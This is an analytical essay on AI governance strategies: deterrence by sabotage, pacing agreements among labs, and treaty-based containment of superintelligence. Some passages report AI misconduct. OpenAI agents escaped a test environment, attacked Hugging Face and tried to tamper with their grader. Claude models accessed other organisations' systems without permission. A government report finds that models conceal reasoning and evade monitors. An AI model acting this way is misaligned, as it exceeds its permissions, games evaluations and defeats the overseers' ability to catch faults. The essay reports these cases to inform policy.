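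*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM can't produce a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. This claim is too strong, because in RAND's example both countries taking care is an equilibrium if sabotage would cut an accelerating country's chances enough. But this holds only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage reliably works, which are the two conditions most in doubt.

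Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied what might tempt a state to attack before a rival gets AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find the danger greatest when leaders believe in the power of advanced AI. The newsletter notes that experts who explain to leaders how much AI could change the balance of power may make war more likely, but that staying quiet would leave those leaders unprepared. MAIM depends on leaders who take superintelligence seriously, since nobody else would risk sabotage to stop it, but those leaders are also the most likely to strike too early. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states that feel they are losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

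Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence for them. They argue that states would spy on each other, misjudge progress and consider attacks even without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make those attacks less likely. This is their best argument, and it is persuasive if governments already see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mazarr sees little sign of that so far. American officials think they are ahead and will stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. If so, public threats of sabotage could create the fear they are supposed to manage.

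Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each spread out and protect its own. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no country would face a single moment when it had to strike or surrender. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, and that it prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces.

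This conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr's Cold War model is the protected submarine, which made a first strike pointless. MAIM's supporters could point instead to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could shelter from the other. Which comparison fits depends on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Well-protected projects would be reassuring if the change were gradual, but if it were sudden, rivals would have good reason to fear a project they couldn't stop. Neither approach does much about loss of control inside a well-protected project, a danger that sabotage could in principle prevent.

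### Using the threat to build a shared institution

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would use the threat of sabotage to push states towards shared control. An international organisation would keep most of the world's most advanced AI chips in a few secure sites, where every member country could watch the work and halt it. Members would normally use shared off-switches and act alone only in extreme cases. Giving many countries the power to stop the work would also keep the organisation from becoming too powerful.

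Countries behind in the race, such as Britain and France, could begin by forming an open coalition. They would announce, in deliberately vague terms, when they might act against a project outside the system. The proposal also addresses a gap in MAIM, which is that two countries with equally capable AI could still race to automate their factories and armies.

The scheme would be weakest and most dangerous at the beginning, before the shared off-switches existed. Britain and France rely on the United States for much of their security, so a threat from them to sabotage American data centres would be hard to believe and could damage the alliance. More countries would also mean more false alarms. If ten countries each had a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that a project was dangerous, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm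 that year. A false alarm that led to a missile strike could start a war, whereas one that led to the use of an off-switch would only cause some delay.

### An old strategy and a harder target

States have attacked each other's weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. MAIM depends on nuclear powers threatening each other over a technology that private companies develop for profit and whose dangerous uses look much like its ordinary ones.

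In its simplest form, MAIM applies the old methods of spying, sabotage and threats to a harder target, and it needs no new institutions. This form is also the least stable, because rivals would be guessing at each other's progress and might strike by mistake. The more stable form would limit how quickly countries could advance a commercial technology and what methods they could use, which no government has done before. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to the more stable form, since states won't accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason. For this to work, states would have to get through the unstable period without a serious mistake and, despite the threats, still trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

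## The case for slowing down together

Rivals could agree to develop AI no faster than safety work can keep up, instead of threatening each other. Supporters call this pacing. It is much less restrictive than a pause or a ban, because models would keep improving.

According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of the leading American developers signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published the best-known case for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which gives two reasons for doing so and proposes a three-step plan.

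### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei's first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, which supports him. Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence of faster progress. Scientific American reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. Writing code is only part of research, which may be why progress has sped up much less than code output.

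Speed is dangerous because it weakens oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the methods people use to secure and monitor them would matter much more. A fault that researchers miss in one generation could pass to the next, and they have less time to find it when generations follow quickly.

His second reason is an incident in July 2026. A large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verified case of a leading developer losing control of one of its models during testing. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and its work on its next model.

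Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, by his own estimate, such a group could take over the internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

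Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) questions whether the world needs an agreement on speed to keep agents inside a badly configured test. It suggests narrower remedies, such as certifying test environments, giving agents as little access as possible and making companies fully liable for negligent releases. These are a good answer to the July incident alone, but a weaker answer to the first reason. Engineers have to rethink these safeguards for each more capable generation, and faster progress gives them less time to do it.

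### The three steps

Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in order, and that some will be much harder than others.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside assessors permanent, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
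3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

The evaluators matter for the later steps too. In an assurance game, a competitor holds back if it is confident enough that the others will, and outside evaluators working inside each company could give competitors that confidence.

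Companies could coordinate through checkpoints. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before the company developed it further. Companies might also agree to limit the computing power they use in training, or how far they use AI to improve AI. For global coordination, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* is sceptical of Anthropic's similar earlier proposal, calling it "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

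Il Foglio draws a useful distinction between the steps. Embedded evaluators require Anthropic to spend money and give up some secrecy, and economists take a signal more seriously when sending it requires a sacrifice. The other two steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so they are demands on others. Amodei could hardly avoid that, since a company that slowed down alone would mostly just fall behind.

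### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law covering the most advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the principles.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before they start training a leading model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
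2. **Testing and auditing.** The government, or auditors it approves, tests the models. It can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company has to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After a large gain in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses the new model to make its successors more capable. The regulator can extend the wait.
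5. **Pacing the frontier.** Each level of capability comes with its own safety and security standards, and the government can stop a company from training or deploying a model that doesn't meet them.

Most of these rules would apply while a model was still inside the company, so they would cover internal models. A review just before release, like the one in President Trump's June order, comes too late to do that. Limits on pace are also one of the few proposals that would be a new kind of measure.

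The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to design the next one, and it could slow progress considerably. Suppose that each doubling of METR's time horizon needs a new generation of models, and that all progress stops during the wait. A 90-day wait would then stretch the doubling time from 110 days to 200, and the horizon would grow about 3.5 times in a year instead of ten. With a 60-day wait, it would grow about 4.4 times. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

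Somebody would have to decide what counts as a large gain. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, much as a state could gradually cross the red lines that deterrence by sabotage depends on.

Anthropic has begun taking smaller measures on its own. Mynavi News reports that it postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that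 time. On the assumptions above, a 14-day wait would reduce yearly growth in the time horizon only from about tenfold to just under eightfold.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the risk reports would have much effect. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and a separate one of its own. A company that followed only the letter of the rules could do much less.

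### What Washington did

Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed his essay on the day he published it in September, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon did too. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and WYSO reports that he delayed selling the company's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'* quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, calling Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible".

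President Trump refused. He called the fears a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to The Straits Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson said emergency legislation would lose the race to China and that the companies should take the lead on safety.

Trump signed the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company, and with OpenAI's president. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control.

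- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

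Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single way of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several White House guests who did not sign, including the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD. The signatories also declared that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to the opposite of a joint slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks praised it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

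The lack of penalties matters more in some races than in others. In the version of RAND's example where each side loses 10 from haste, a competitor gains 14 by breaking its word while the other is careful. Evaluators can tell each company what the others are doing, but they can't remove that gain. A penalty above 14 would remove it, and one above 24 would make care the better choice whatever the other side did. If the shared danger is large enough to turn the race into an assurance game, good information might be enough without a penalty.

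### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has gone furthest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave its six METR evaluators company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

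METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the company has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval before it publishes.

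OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and agreed a scope of work with each. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to redact is a serious limit because the facts a company most wants to keep secret often show how risky its models are. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment are an example.

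Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a more basic objection to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can fine the bank. Karpf thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also argues that because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply there.

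The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also describes personal ties between METR and Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. These ties don't show that METR's findings are biased, and its report on Anthropic was not especially flattering, but they are a good reason for someone other than the company to choose the evaluators.

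Amodei's November proposal addresses part of Karpf's objection, since it would make evaluators compulsory. It leaves open who would pay them and who would appoint them.

### The bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

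- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

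The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, and it addresses Karpf's point about banks better than Amodei's voluntary scheme does. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's November trend continued, the time horizon of the best models would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help these bills. A president who opposes a slowdown could still veto them, and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override the veto.

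### Whether the plan serves its authors

Many critics think the plan would mainly help the companies that propose it. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and would benefit from all of its own proposals. He thinks the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, could already be much tougher on the industry. Sacks similarly called the plan a way to lock in an early lead through rules that would hamper newer rivals.

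The New Indian Express answers Trump's question about why an industry would ask for regulation by citing the economist George Stigler. He argued half a century ago that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative applies this to AI, arguing that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that open models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones, might suffer most.

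A common speed limit would tend to keep AI companies in their current order, which gives the leader a reason to support it. That explains Anthropic's position better than the support from Musk and Hassabis, whose companies would find it harder to catch up. But all three companies might gain against newcomers. The effect on start-ups depends on whom the law covers. Amodei would apply it only to companies with models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they became serious competitors.

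Competition law is another obstacle, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including bare agreements to restrict output, and a safety argument is unlikely to save such an agreement. For other kinds of cooperation, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise by several companies to slow down together looks like a restriction of output, so it is much harder to defend than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule.

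Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in September and suggested that governments mediate or waive the rules. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This view has some basis, since Amodei wants American companies to slow down while the United States keeps its limits on chip sales to China and protects its models better. The New Indian Express compares his proposal with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the country that is behind may speed up when the leader pauses.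 In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe changes that country's decision, and chip controls don't create that fear.

### Promises under commercial pressure

Voluntary limits also have a poor record. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case from 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, it had not published the full definition. The company replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version stated which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. Both accounts can be true, and voluntary limits are weak because a company can rewrite its own promises.

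The pressure has grown since then. On the day of the White House accord, Basu writes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the July incident. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing new leading models after September, on the grounds that they had promised to moderate their pace, not to stop.

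Amodei thinks competition can also work in favour of safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its race to superintelligence along with its safety practices, and thinks the benefit isn't worth the harm if those practices are still far from adequate.

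### Whether time would buy safety

The argument for pacing fails if companies can't do anything useful with the extra time. Amodei concedes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act on their own. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can cheat, deceive and attack, so researchers can study real failures. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

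Researchers only need models that show the failures they want to fix, and the July incident suggests that present models do. This weakens the objection that, by the same argument, developers should continue because next year's models will be even better test subjects.

AI might also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and a tendency to flatter users, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this carried over to larger models, a slowdown of a few months could produce a great deal of safety research. But the experiment covered failures that people already knew how to measure, and the hardest problem in alignment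 is failures that nobody has thought to test for.

AI is much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. So AI can search quickly for a fix once somebody has defined the problem, but people still have to choose the problems and judge the results. This strengthens the case for pacing, because human judgement takes time even when companies can buy more computing power for their automated researchers.

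The time may also lose value as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that written reasoning is one of the main things overseers read. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

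This is evidence against leaving the research for later. If models become harder to monitor with each generation, a month spent studying the present ones is more useful than a month spent later, when a model might hide the faults that researchers are looking for. In that case, a slowdown without better monitoring would only postpone the problem. Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make the difference. On METR's November trend, six weeks is a little over a third of a doubling.

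A year or two may also be far too little. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes a careful company can build powerful AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safety was impossible, but a company with shareholders and rivals has strong reasons not to reach that conclusion. People who think the problem may take decades want a different remedy, such as the permanent ban on superintelligence that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed.

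### What delay would cost

Every month of delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei feels this strongly. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, say a slowdown could also delay the gains from abundant robotic labour.

Under simple assumptions, delaying AI by a year would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI arriving a year sooner would prevent a third of those deaths, or 20 million. In a world of eight billion people, a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk also amounts to 20 million expected deaths. The calculation leaves out the poverty and illness that AI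 might relieve, which count against delay, and all future generations, who count heavily in its favour.

The threshold is low, but delay reduces the risk only if companies use the time well and less careful rivals don't take their place. Someone who expects either condition to fail could accept all the numbers and still oppose a slowdown.

How much people would lose from a slowdown would also depend on what it restricted. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people take years to put new AI to use, hospitals and companies could keep benefiting from existing models while developers held back the next ones. A limit on automated AI research would first affect AI labs' own work, while a broad limit on computing power could also slow the use of AI in medicine.

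Fist and Khan accept that companies might automate AI research soon and that this might be very dangerous, but they are not sure of either. They therefore want the government to prepare now to slow automated research later if it has to, by taking steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. They think that with good preparation, society might manage the risks while AI's capabilities advance faster and spread more widely than they do today.

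## The case for containing the technology by agreement

Supporters of containment want governments to agree on how far anyone may develop AI, because a company could obey every limit on the pace of development and still end up building superintelligence. Some of them want nobody to build superintelligence for decades.

### Three meanings of containment

The word "containment" has three meanings in debates about AI. Engineers use it to mean keeping an AI system inside its test environment, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026 when its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Strategists use it to mean holding back a rival country, as the United States tried to hold back the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Other writers use it to mean limiting the technology itself, whoever is developing it.

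Success in one sense doesn't bring success in the others. A secure test environment at one company wouldn't stop a careless company elsewhere, and keeping chips from China wouldn't prevent an accident in California. But the wish to hold back a rival can lead to limits on everyone. Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, argues in *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* that reaching AGI before China wouldn't make the United States safe. If China later built a system that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, the United States would still be in danger, however good its own system was. China has the same reason to fear American systems, so Adler thinks each country has an interest in limits that bind both.

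### Why technologies usually spread

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, made the general argument for containment in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage. He wants engineers, companies, lawmakers and diplomats to work on this together.

Suleyman doubts that agreements to contain AI can succeed. Useful technologies have almost always spread, because people want them and they get cheaper. He expects AI to be especially hard to hold back, since it improves quickly, has uses everywhere, can act on its own and lets a small group do harm on a large scale. Governments want it for power, companies want it for profit, and researchers want to publish their work. Nuclear weapons are his main exception, though only a partial one. Few countries have them because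 they are expensive, difficult to make and terrifying, but the world has still come close to nuclear war by accident.

Suleyman's claim early in the book that containment is not possible is hard to reconcile with his later claim that it must be. He fears that uncontrolled spread of the technology could lead to catastrophe, and that the surveillance needed to prevent it could lead to dictatorship. He looks for a narrow course that avoids both, and he values control over the supply of chips mainly as a way to gain time.

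His doubts concern AI in general. A ban on superintelligence alone would be easier in that no economy depends on superintelligence yet, as Katzke and Futerman point out. But it would also be harder, because a single failure could defeat its purpose. By contrast, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a fair success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs outside it.

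### The atomic plans of 1946

The closest precedent is an attempt, within a year of Hiroshima, to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department wrote what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, oversaw the work, David Lilienthal chaired the advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

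The advisers thought that a promise not to build bombs would fail even if inspectors checked it. The plants that make fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The advisers proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous step. Countries would do only safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants too, and time to respond.

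President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

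The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the talks continued. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union, which had its own project under way during the talks, tested a bomb in 1949.

An AI agreement might avoid the dispute over who goes first. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, so any order of steps favoured one of them. Nobody has superintelligence, so the United States and China could stop training on the same day. They would still start from unequal positions, with the United States giving up the chance to extend its lead and China agreeing to stay behind. The dispute over the veto would also be as hard to settle as it was in 1946.

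### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed modern proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles by four researchers at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop AI from advancing but let people keep using existing models. The researchers want the halt to come before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

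They want the treaty to cover the whole world. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would handle daily decisions.

Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits the amount of computation used to train it, which is easier to measure. Computation is counted in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation.

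- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP into the further training of a model that already exists.

The highest limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of 2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows where the danger begins. They set a separate limit for existing models because many are already available for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can prevent large improvements to them. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical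 technology and self-driving cars.

#### Chips and research

The limits on training would achieve little if people could train models in secret. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, put it in a declared site and accept monitoring of its use. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer with an undeclared cluster of that size would take a long time to train a forbidden model.

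Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to their destination. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. The council could cap yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and build superintelligence before others could respond.

A model's capability depends on its training methods as well as on computation, and researchers keep finding better methods. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that nobody may do, fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery,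 would remain legal.

There may be fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The main legal precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with freedom of speech.

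#### Enforcement

If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use a cyberattack or military force to stop a superintelligence project in a member country or elsewhere. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, say what would make it stop, and not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

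The council acts by consensus, so as drafted the United States or China could block a finding that it had cheated, or even a special inspection of its own suspected sites. The final penalty for either of them is therefore an attack by the other, which is the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on for deterrence. The treaty would make that threat safer in some ways, by replacing a vague red line with a published numerical limit and giving an accused country five days to explain itself. But an attack could still start a war between nuclear powers. Baruch's proposal, which ruled out the veto, never became a treaty. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, and it is hard to imagine either country signing without it.

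#### Ending the agreement

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that before the limits are lifted, alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and a development project that the whole world could monitor. They think this could take decades, though even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Relaxing the limits would require American and Chinese consent, so either country could keep them in place indefinitely.

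A country could leave the agreement after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It would still be open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms are stricter than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left before it tested a bomb.

### Costs and weak points of the draft

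Scher and colleagues list serious drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres. There is also no political will for such an agreement yet. Scher and colleagues therefore describe a gradual route, starting with joint declarations and emergency communication channels, then advance notice of large training runs, and later binding limits.

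Scher and colleagues also chose to let AI chips continue to exist. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it might act before others could intervene. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on tracking and enforcement to limit it.

Progress since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft has weakened one of its assumptions. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not speed up AI research much, so inspectors would mainly have to prevent new training. They warned that once a model could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control what people used it for, which is much harder to check. METR now credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though people still direct the work.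 If all new training stopped today, companies would still have models that could help them find better algorithms, so the agreement would depend more on its ban on research than Scher and colleagues planned.

### Other ways to draw the line

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different boundary in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), which he later expanded as *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. People could still build a very capable research tool that doesn't act on its own, or a self-driving car that only drives. Aguirre would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that come close to combining all three.

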